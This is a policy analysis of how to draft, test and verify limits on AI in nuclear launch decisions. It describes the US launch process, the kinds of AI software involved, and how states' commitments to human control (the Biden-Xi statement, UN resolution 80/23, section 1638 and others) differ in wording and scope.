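# Red lines for AI in nuclear weapons decisions: how to write them, test them and verify them

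## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI can enter it

A red line for AI in nuclear weapons decisions is a stated limit on what a state will let an AI system do in detecting an attack, weighing a response and firing. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of these weapons, but no two of them have agreed on what that rules out for an AI system. Anyone drafting a red line needs to understand something of the launch process, because it is a series of detections, judgements, conversations and coded messages, and software already does part of the work at several steps.

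Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support the decision on nuclear use and carry orders to the forces. The American system is the best documented. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it comprises 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Operating and modernising it will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. NC3 has to meet two demands that are in tension. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, which officers call positive control, and must never work otherwise, which they call negative control.

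People often conflate NC3 with nuclear command and control, or NC2, as Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, through the chain of command. NC3 is the means of exercising it. US doctrine gives NC2 five functions:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.
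- Planning: drawing up and changing the plans for using the weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making: assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute or terminate an operation, or to destroy or disable weapons.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses a different list of five NC3 functions, taken from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy: detection, warning and attack characterisation; adaptive planning; presidential conferencing; receipt and execution of the president's orders; and management and direction of forces. The two lists largely overlap, but a ban on AI "in the decision-making function" would cover little more than the conference call under this list, whereas it would cover the judgement under the other.

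### From sensor to weapon

Only the president can order the use of a US nuclear weapon. Military leaders may advise the president and must then transmit and carry out the president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the process surrounding that decision, partly from interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces.

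The process starts years before any crisis. Each president keeps or replaces written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs turn this guidance into more detailed instructions. Planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The result is a menu of strike options, the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. STRATCOM keeps revising it. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, planners take them off the target list. An AI program that ranks targets during routine planning can therefore shape the president's options in a crisis, even if it has no role in the launch itself.

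Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. Former launch officer Bruce Blair described what would follow in a minute-by-minute timeline published by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). Within about a minute, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors and send the data to warning teams at STRATCOM, the joint US-Canadian command NORAD and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center. By the fourth minute, the STRATCOM and NORAD teams must report their initial confidence that the attack is real as none, medium or high.

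Radar stations in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) later than satellites do, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. The delay matters because the main safeguard against a false alarm, such as the one a Soviet satellite system produced in 1983, is agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, known as dual phenomenology. Accounts differ on how binding this safeguard is. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Knight-Boyle's account, the president could hear of an attack within minutes of launch and could order a strike before the ground radars provide any data, and Hays allows that satellite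 data alone might be enough to wake the president. The most likely reading is that the two-sensor rule applies to what the warning teams certify and does not restrict what the president may do.

Officers then hold a conference call, normally adding increasingly senior people until someone asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the duty chief at the National Military Command Center would probably connect the president at once. Some advisers may be unreachable. The call begins as an emergency conference about what is happening and becomes a formal nuclear decision conference when the president wants to discuss nuclear options.

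The president can then choose an option from the black book, which a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the "football", do nothing, or ask for an option that is not in the book. STRATCOM calls this last possibility adaptive planning. Its staff can plan a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but one with hundreds would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers still have to review it.

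To give the order, the president proves his or her identity with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". The command center then writes an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several radio and satellite channels at once, including very-low-frequency signals that reach submarines under water. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. Two people have to act together, and most weapons have an electronic lock, the permissive action link, that opens only with a separate code. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but an ICBM can't be recalled once it is launched.

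Under launch on warning (firing after detection but before the incoming warheads explode), a president would have less than half an hour to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* estimates that missiles from land take about 30 minutes to reach the United States and missiles from submarines near the coast about 15. Once the order is out, US ICBMs need about two minutes to launch and US submarine missiles about twelve, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk. An attack could destroy the silo-based ICBMs on the ground, so they would have to launch before the warheads arrive. That leaves at most 28 minutes in a land-based attack, and a president who waits for radar has about 18 of them for the briefing, the choice and the authentication. In a submarine attack the total is 13 minutes,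 and four may have passed by the time of the first confidence report. There is also pressure to act while the president is alive, because the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that it will be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor.

Other crises are slower. Leaders may have days or weeks, as Shanahan notes, and the president may be the one who alerts the military. Detection then relies on intelligence about troop movements and dispersing missiles, and analysts debate what it means. Planners have time to tailor options, and lawyers have time to review them. Only the last steps still take two and twelve minutes. In a half-hour attack, the software that matters is whatever engineers installed beforehand, but over two weeks staff can bring in general-purpose tools to summarise reports, forecast the rival's next move and draft options. A rule written with the half-hour attack in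 mind would not cover those uses.

### Other states, and what is secret

Saltini and colleagues describe Russia as also running a vast, decades-old system under a single decision-maker. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership. China has a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit, so it could adopt new technology faster. In India, a Political Council under the prime minister makes the decision, with support from an Executive Council. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under its prime minister. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the worry that a single strike could disable them. A rule about "the president's decision" would fit some of these arrangements badly.

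Much of the detail is classified, even for the United States. Saltini and colleagues had to use open literature to infer what several subsystems do. Hays reports that the Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are secret. The US government deliberately does not disclose whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or after riding out the whole attack. Sources also define terms differently, so a treaty would need its own definitions. Hays uses "launch under attack" for waiting until the first warheads have exploded, whereas the Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it for launching before they arrive, as US officials usually do.

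### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers at least three things in this debate. The oldest is fixed-rule automation, in which people write if-then rules that engineers can read and test, and the same input always gives the same output. The second is machine learning, in which the system learns its behaviour from data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a workshop report, lists the consequences, including behaviour that the designers did not anticipate and failures when real conditions differ from the training data. Such failures are a problem for a system meant to recognise a large nuclear attack, since nobody has data from one. The third is the large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, analyse material and recommend actions. Developers turn LLMs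 into agents by letting them plan several steps and carry them out through other software.

A rule that fits one kind of AI can miss another. If a ban on AI covers fixed-rule systems, it outlaws the sort of warning computers the United States has relied on since the 1950s. If it leaves them out, a state could build an automatic launch system entirely from if-then statements without breaking the ban. Requiring a person to approve every action does little about a learned classifier, because the classifier takes no action and only changes what people believe is coming. A rule limited to certified NC3 equipment does not cover an LLM that an intelligence analyst uses. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, thinks LLMs outside the nuclear system arguably pose a more immediate risk than people assume, because their output can enter nuclear assessments without attribution. He also thinks it is far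 easier to tell AI agents what to do than to enforce what they must not do.

The categories also overlap. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, class expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgement) as deterministic, but a page later describe them as using machine learning and improving with experience. This inconsistency is tolerable in a primer, but in a prohibition that exempted "deterministic systems" it would leave unclear whether expert systems were exempt.

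The table sets the three kinds against the six places where AI could enter. Some cells describe working systems and others only possibilities.

| Entry point | Fixed rules | Machine learning | LLM or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | Raises an alert when heat or trajectory readings pass a threshold | Separates launches from debris and solar reflections | Summarises intelligence on a rival's intentions |
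| Decision support | Calculates impact points and time to impact | Estimates how likely various threats are | Proposes courses of action and predicts the reply |
| Targeting | Computes flight paths to known targets | Finds mobile launchers in satellite images | Re-ranks targets and drafts new strike options |
| Communications | Composes the launch message after a human decision | Spots jamming or false signals | Reroutes traffic around damaged links on its own |
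| Maintenance | Reports the readiness of forces | Predicts which parts will fail | Schedules repairs and orders parts |
| Delivery vehicles | Steers along a programmed path | Recognises a target on approach | Changes route or target in flight |

Using AI in maintenance worries almost nobody, and the Federation's participants thought it could make the weapons safer. Communications are a greater concern, although they look just as routine. Hays describes software that reconfigures message routes and unintentionally cuts out key decision-makers, which shifts authority to whoever is still connected. Delivery vehicles come at the end of the chain, where a rule about who may order a launch no longer has any effect. If a vehicle could choose a different target after release, it could strike one that no human had approved.

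Strategic warning can also mean trying to foresee a political crisis before any missile moves. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), a US policy group, worked with Britain's Alan Turing Institute to assess how far current AI systems can make such geopolitical judgements. This work is outside NC3 by any definition, but it could affect how a president interprets the first report from the satellites.

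### What is publicly known about actual use

The United States already uses fixed-rule AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to combine early-warning data from multiple command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The workshop's participants thought the country was probably exploring machine learning, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the family that includes LLMs. The most concrete case is NORAD's Pathfinder, which Mishra and Reiner say merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to sit in separate systems. They also list failure prediction, image analysis and the reading of diplomatic messages as NC3 uses, but they do not clearly separate what these tools do from what they could do, so the list is weak evidence that any of them are in service.

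Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal NC2 procedures, which seems to contradict the Federation's report from three months earlier. Much of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI, since the Federation includes if-then programs and Shanahan is concerned with newer models.

Saltini and colleagues, by contrast, call it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They cite OpenAI's arrangement to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its reasoning models, and a classified project in which Anthropic and the US government evaluate an Anthropic model in the nuclear domain. These laboratories design and maintain warheads, but they do not run the warning network or write launch orders.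 In the same primer, Saltini and colleagues predict that a new naval data link will include AI, though they concede that its manufacturer does not mention AI.

Officials' public statements are more modest. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and would keep a human in the loop. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Much of the American system is also too old to run modern AI in operations. Participants in the Federation's workshop saw this as a chance to set terms before the new equipment arrives, and knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add AI. There is even less public evidence about China, and according to the workshop, Washington and Beijing each assume that the other is pursuing ways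 of combining AI with NC3.

### In, on and out of the loop

Cotton's phrase has a fairly exact meaning. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene, either because no one built a way to do so or because the action is over too quickly. "Human control", the phrase in most state commitments, is broader and has no agreed definition.

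The labels only make sense for a particular action, and a launch involves many. People are in the loop when the president authenticates an order and when two crew members act on it. But software classifies the early alert and passes it upward based on preset thresholds, as Saltini and colleagues describe. Officers then examine what arrives, which is closer to being on the loop. A government could truthfully promise a human in the loop for launch without promising anything about the alert that led to it.

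### What makes a statement a red line

A usable red line names an actor and an act, sets a boundary, and includes a way to tell whether someone has crossed it. The statement "Humans will always remain in control of nuclear weapons" meets almost none of these requirements. It does not specify whose conduct it binds or which act would break it, and two honest officials could examine the same computer and disagree about whether it complies.

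For comparison, an invented clause could read: "Strategic Command will not connect any software to the equipment that issues launch orders if an order could then leave without two officers each entering a code, and it will log every change to that equipment." The actor is a command whose commander can be held responsible. The act is connecting software, which people do on a particular day, and "any software" covers a simple if-then program as well as an AI agent. The boundary is the point at which an order could go out without the two codes. The state's own inspectors can examine the log and test the equipment, but whether a foreign government could ever see the log is a separate and harder problem.

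The clause does not cover warning and advice, which are hard to write this kind of rule for. "Leaders shall not rely too heavily on AI assessments" has an actor and something like an act, but reliance is a matter of degree, and no one could say exactly when it became too heavy. The drafter has to look for a specific event to regulate instead. Shanahan suggests that national security leaders should require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. An auditor could at least find a missing disclosure.

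## What nuclear-armed states have already promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, or at least of the decision to use them. None of their statements is a treaty, and hardly any specify an act that an inspector could observe. The Arms Control Association calls this a broad but loose consensus in its reference page *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026). It found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

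The exact wording still matters to a drafter, because one or two words can determine whether a commitment covers a warning computer. The table lists the main commitments by date. Most of the wording is as the Association quotes it, and the Russian text is an unofficial machine translation.

| State and text | Date | Key words | Acts covered | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Control in general | National policy |
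| France, UK and US, working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Critical steps in warning, advice and execution | Political commitment |
| US, Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for critical actions behind decisions to "initiate and terminate" use | As above, plus the order to stop | Policy of one administration |
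| More than 60 states, REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | Repeats the working paper's phrase and calls it "especially crucial" | As in the working paper | Non-binding |
| China and US, Biden-Xi statement | November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use | Leaders' statement |
| US, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act | Fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Execution | Statement of policy in a statute |
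| Pakistan, reply to the UN on military AI | After December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision to use | Statement of support |
| China, arms control white paper | November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility"; weapons stay "under human control" | Weapons systems in general | National policy |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over NC3 | The whole system | Recommendation |
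| India, statement in Geneva | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | All decisions about the weapons | National statement |
| US, report to the NPT conference | May 2026 | "in all cases" a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" decisions to start or end use | Warning, advice, execution and the order to stop | Statement of current policy |
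| Russia, report to the NPT conference | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | None in particular | Statement of current practice |
| France, report to the NPT conference | 2026 | Refers back to the August 2022 commitment | As in the working paper | Statement of current policy |

Israel and North Korea have no entry on the Association's page. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so a public promise about who controls them would amount to an admission. The clearest public evidence on either country is its voting record at the United Nations, but votes there are poor evidence of what a state does with its own weapons.

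### What turns on a phrase

Here are three hypothetical programs. A classifier reads satellite data and reports an attack to the president without an analyst's review. A ranking program sorts the strike options in the black book from best to worst. A messaging program takes the president's choice, writes the launch order and sends it to the crews.

The Biden-Xi statement allows all three. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed it in Lima on 16 November 2024, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The classifier and the ranking program run before that decision, and the messaging program runs after it. A president who had six minutes, a false report and one recommended option would still have made the decision, and both governments could say they had kept their word. A leader who switched on an automatic launch system early in a crisis could arguably also claim to have made the decision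 and kept the agreement.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia similar to the one it had made with Britain and France, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. That joint statement is much broader than the Lima sentence, which Xi accepted six months later. But the Lima sentence is the only text in the table that two rival nuclear powers adopted together. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats it as confirmation of China's position.

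The 2022 working paper can cover all three programs. "Informing" applies to the classifier and the ranking program, and "executing" applies to the messaging program. But the commitment covers only "critical" actions, and the three governments didn't publish a list of those. One of those governments could decide that the classifier's report isn't critical because an officer sees it on a screen before the president does. The requirement for human "involvement" is also easy to meet, since the officer watching the screen is involved.

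In a second, less often quoted commitment in the same working paper, the three governments promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. This commitment doesn't mention AI, but Su and colleagues read the two together as implying some restraint in adopting AI and some backup for when it fails. Time may be easier to write into a red line than human control, because an inspector can measure minutes. A tool that cut the president's deliberation from ten minutes to four would be hard to reconcile with this promise, even if a person approved every step.

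The American texts of October 2022 and May 2026 are the only ones in the table that call for a human *in* the loop. The others use "human control", "oversight" or "involvement", and a state could claim to satisfy those with a human who is only *on* the loop. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop", which the Association quotes, concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition makes sense for execution, but it is much less clear what it means for informing, because a classifier has no target and can make an error without an operator authorising anything.

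"Terminate" matters because a president can still call back bombers that have taken off. Suppose software that screens incoming messages for enemy forgeries rejects the recall as a fake. A rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons wouldn't cover this, because the president has already made that decision. The American wording also requires a person in the loop for carrying out the order to stop. But a clause saying that "no automated system may initiate or terminate a nuclear operation" would go too far, because it would also outlaw a safeguard, the electronic lock that blocks a launch when the codes don't match.

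The two American texts also differ. The Biden administration's review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report dropped those words and added "in all cases". The newer wording could be weaker, though it sounds stricter, because a lawyer could read it as satisfied by one person somewhere in the process of informing the president. The older wording attached the duty to each critical action. Perhaps nobody intended to change the meaning. More importantly, both administrations kept warning and advice inside the commitment, despite having little else in common on arms control.

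Section 1638 is the only text in the table that a legislature has enacted, and it is narrower than the policy documents. Its clause on human action covers only the "execution of decisions by the President", so the classifier and the ranking program fall outside it. Even the messaging program might be allowed if the crews still have to turn their keys. Encode, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, welcomed the section in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* and read it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. The wording seems to support that reading. Congress also wrote that AI "should not" compromise the principle, where a prohibition would normally use "shall not". How far such a statement of policy binds the Pentagon is a question of domestic law.

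The remaining national statements are looser, but not all in the same way:

- China's white paper concerns "all relevant weapons systems", with nothing specific to nuclear weapons, and gives the purpose of control as preventing unauthorised actions. That fits a machine that fires without orders. It doesn't fit one that gives its commanders bad advice.
- India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in late 2025 that humans would take decisions *to use* nuclear weapons. Three months later its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke of decisions *regarding* nuclear weapons, which would take in raising the alert level or moving warheads to their launchers. However, Misri also said that these decisions would remain "under human control", which is weaker than saying that humans would take them.
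- Pakistan supports the principle and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty that term means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so Pakistan hasn't clearly included itself.
- Russia reports that human judgement plays a decisive role, especially through oversight by its top military and political leaders. This describes how things are. It sets no limit that Russia could later exceed.

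Pakistan went further when it endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which repeats the phrase about informing and executing. On paper, Pakistan has accepted a wider principle than China, India or Russia. But the endorsing states only recognise that human control is crucial and do not undertake to maintain it. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

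### The sentence that left the 2023 declaration

The United States had earlier tried to get many governments to endorse the same phrase. In February 2023 it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the working paper's language on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The version it launched internationally that November omitted that language. Su and colleagues report that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state responsible, explained that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

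The public explanation leaves out which allies objected and to what. They can't all have found the words themselves unacceptable, because France and Britain had co-written them the year before and more than 60 states endorsed them in the Blueprint ten months later. It is plausible that the United States wanted many states to sign general rules for military AI, and that a nuclear sentence would have delayed this. If so, drafters face a trade-off. A nuclear clause in a broad agreement on military AI is the easiest part to drop when negotiators need more signatures. A separate nuclear text avoids that risk but may not attract the states that have the weapons. The General Assembly tried a separate text in 2025.

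### Resolution 80/23

Mexico led the effort. The United Nations' record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. All six states belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2021 ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) describes the measure as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in NC3.

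The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. As published in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands continued human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this, and affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also put those policies into operation and, as far as security allows, voluntarily tell relevant forums how.
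3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps such as exchanges of information.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The first paragraph covers more than any national statement, because NC3 includes every radar and radio link. That breadth makes it hard to apply. Nobody can strictly control every signal in a communications network, so the commitment has to rely mostly on "oversight". The paragraph also doesn't specify who it applies to. The second paragraph applies to "nuclear-weapon states", a term that leaves the same doubt about India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as Pakistan's statement does.

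Its wording on launch decisions is also awkward. The Assembly presumably meant to target a machine that decides on nuclear use by itself. But a system also literally "initiates" a decision when it raises an alarm that makes the president choose, and early-warning computers have done that for decades. A system that fires on conditions a leader approved last month, however, does not initiate a decision, because the leader has already made it. The Assembly could have avoided both readings by forbidding an act, such as sending a launch order that no person has authorised since the attack began.

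A General Assembly resolution of this kind has only the legal force of a recommendation, despite the verb "demands". No nuclear-armed state supported this one, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes. The plenary vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A month earlier, the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents in the committee as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained on the resolution. Eight states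 also voted against the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda.

The vote does not show that nine governments reject human control. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, restated their commitment to human control in informing and executing nuclear decisions while explaining their opposition. Their only stated objection was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. India (2025) made a similar point in explaining its abstention, saying that AI might improve NC3, that states shouldn't stigmatise a whole technology, and that some of the concepts lacked a common interpretation.

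The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities to use AI to verify disarmament and make it more transparent, but not better warning or fewer false alarms, which are the benefits a nuclear command would care about. Japan and Switzerland, which have no nuclear weapons, raised similar concerns, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan said it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

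The complaint is a weak explanation for a "no" vote on its own. The operative paragraphs forbid only AI systems that start launch decisions by themselves, which France, Britain and the United States say they would never build. The forum probably mattered as much to the United States as the wording did. In the same weeks it voted against a general resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024, and Bjertén and Varella quote its warning about "creating a global governance regime". Objections to the forum don't explain the British and French votes, because neither country is on the UN's full list of states that opposed the general resolution or abstained on it. Britain and France seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as nuclear command is left out.

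Two of the resolution's supporters thought it fell short, for different reasons. Switzerland said it did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field and lacked concrete follow-up. Switzerland also abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical flaws, arguing that malfunction and intrusion are risks of any digital system and that the paragraph might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to find common ground, and that the nuclear-armed states still did not support it. The concessions won no votes from those states, though they may have won some from others.

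### Does a rule about AI approve of human use?

Some states without nuclear weapons have a more basic worry, that "only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons" seems to imply that humans are allowed to use them. A government that considers any nuclear use unlawful would then have helped write rules for how to do it. That legal view has support from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Su and colleagues quote as finding it extremely doubtful that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in line with the laws of war.

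Zimbabwe (2025) voted for resolution 80/23 but tried to prevent this reading. It offered its support "not as a license for any use or threat of use" and added that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. At the same committee meeting, speaking about a different disarmament text, Equatorial Guinea rejected the idea that any nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable, since the bomb causes global devastation however it is launched. That objection would apply directly to the French, British and American commitment, which appears in a working paper titled *Principles and responsible practices for nuclear weapon states*.

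The worry is logically weak, because forbidding one way of reaching a decision doesn't authorise the others. But it has more force politically. A nuclear-armed state that never meant to automate a launch gives up almost nothing by making a pledge about AI, and it can then announce something responsible at a conference where others are asking about disarmament.

Mexico and its co-sponsors addressed the problem in the resolution's text. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" qualifies each of the first three operative paragraphs, and the preamble affirms that measures to reduce nuclear risk do not replace disarmament. France, Britain and the United States did not object to either passage when they explained their votes, so such language may be easy to include. It also appears to satisfy the states most likely to object. On 4 December 2026, at the first conference to review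 the ban treaty, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Russia's objection to the vocabulary

Russia accepts human control as a principle but resists most attempts to define it in more detail. In a comment on a December 2024 UN resolution about military AI, it called human control over weapons that use AI an important constraint and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any decision to use force. It opposed several terms that other states want in international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".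 It said international law does not clearly define these terms. Russia prefers to leave open several means of exercising control.

The criticism is partly fair. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a later and longer SIPRI study, finds that each country has its own understanding of human control and that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. Two governments that promise "meaningful" control but mean different things by it have agreed on very little. But the criticism applies just as well to the words Russia uses. International law doesn't define a "decisive role" either, and a state that rejects every qualifying term but keeps the bare phrase "human control" remains free to decide what the phrase requires.

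Pakistan's statement contains "meaningful human control", and Russia won't sign a text that includes the phrase. A drafter can get around this by dropping "meaningful" and specifying what people must do. For example, "Two officers must each enter a code before the system can transmit a launch order" needs no definition of "meaningful", and it meets Russia's stated objection. Russia could still refuse on other grounds.

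### What was said after Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, around the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders there. The account of what they agreed about military AI comes from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in an interview with the television channel CNBC on 20 November. Bessent used the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. In the Reuters story that appeared as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the secretary describes the agreement in three different ways:

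- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These would be three different rules. The first requires a person to take part in every military decision, however small, although the machine apparently still makes it. The second and third cover only major actions, and nobody has said which actions count as major. A nuclear strike plainly does, so a fully automatic launch would break all three rules. The classifier and the ranking program would break none of them if the president gave the order, unless an attack warning counts as a military decision. "Involved" requires less than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed, and none of the three phrases mentions nuclear weapons.

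The two governments have put less in writing than Bessent described. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's phrase covers AI in general and does not mention military or nuclear decisions. A week after the interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

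After Lima, by contrast, the Chinese Foreign Ministry included the sentence on nuclear weapons in its own account of the meeting, in nearly the same words as the American account. A negotiator who wants to hold Beijing or Washington to a shared text on AI and nuclear launch therefore has to rely on the November 2024 wording, which refers to the "decision to use" nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

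## Prohibiting AI from ordering or carrying out a launch

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is the narrowest proposed red line and the one that most governments already say they accept. Drafters still have to define "launching", which covers at least three acts: someone decides to fire, people and equipment pass the order to the crews, and the weapon steers itself to its target. Software already does much of the second and nearly all of the third. A ban written with only one act in mind can miss the others or outlaw equipment that has worked for decades.

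### Deciding, transmitting and guiding

A ban on machines *deciding* to launch would stop a state from building a system that fires whenever its sensor readings meet a preset condition. It should exempt software that calculates flight times or prepares strike options, and locks that block an unauthorised launch. The Lima statement and the UN resolution leave a gap that is harder to address, because a leader who switched on an automatic system can claim to have made the decision already. A drafter can close this gap by requiring a person with launch authority to order each specific strike within a fixed number of hours before the weapons leave their launchers. A leader could still renew a standing order every morning, so the clause should also ban orders that depend on a condition a machine will assess later.

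A ban on *transmitting* has to be narrower, because machines carry every launch order. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that more automation could help an order get through when communications are degraded. The ban needs to cover a program that sends an order nobody gave or changes the order the president gave. The state's own inspectors could test for this in an exercise by checking every order that leaves the system against a recorded human authorisation.

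A careless ban would do the most damage if it covered *guiding* a weapon after release, since every ballistic missile steers without a crew. Even a ban limited to AI would affect more weapons than a drafter might expect. AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard as using AI-enabled controls to adjust their flight. A workable rule would let the weapon change its route but not its target.

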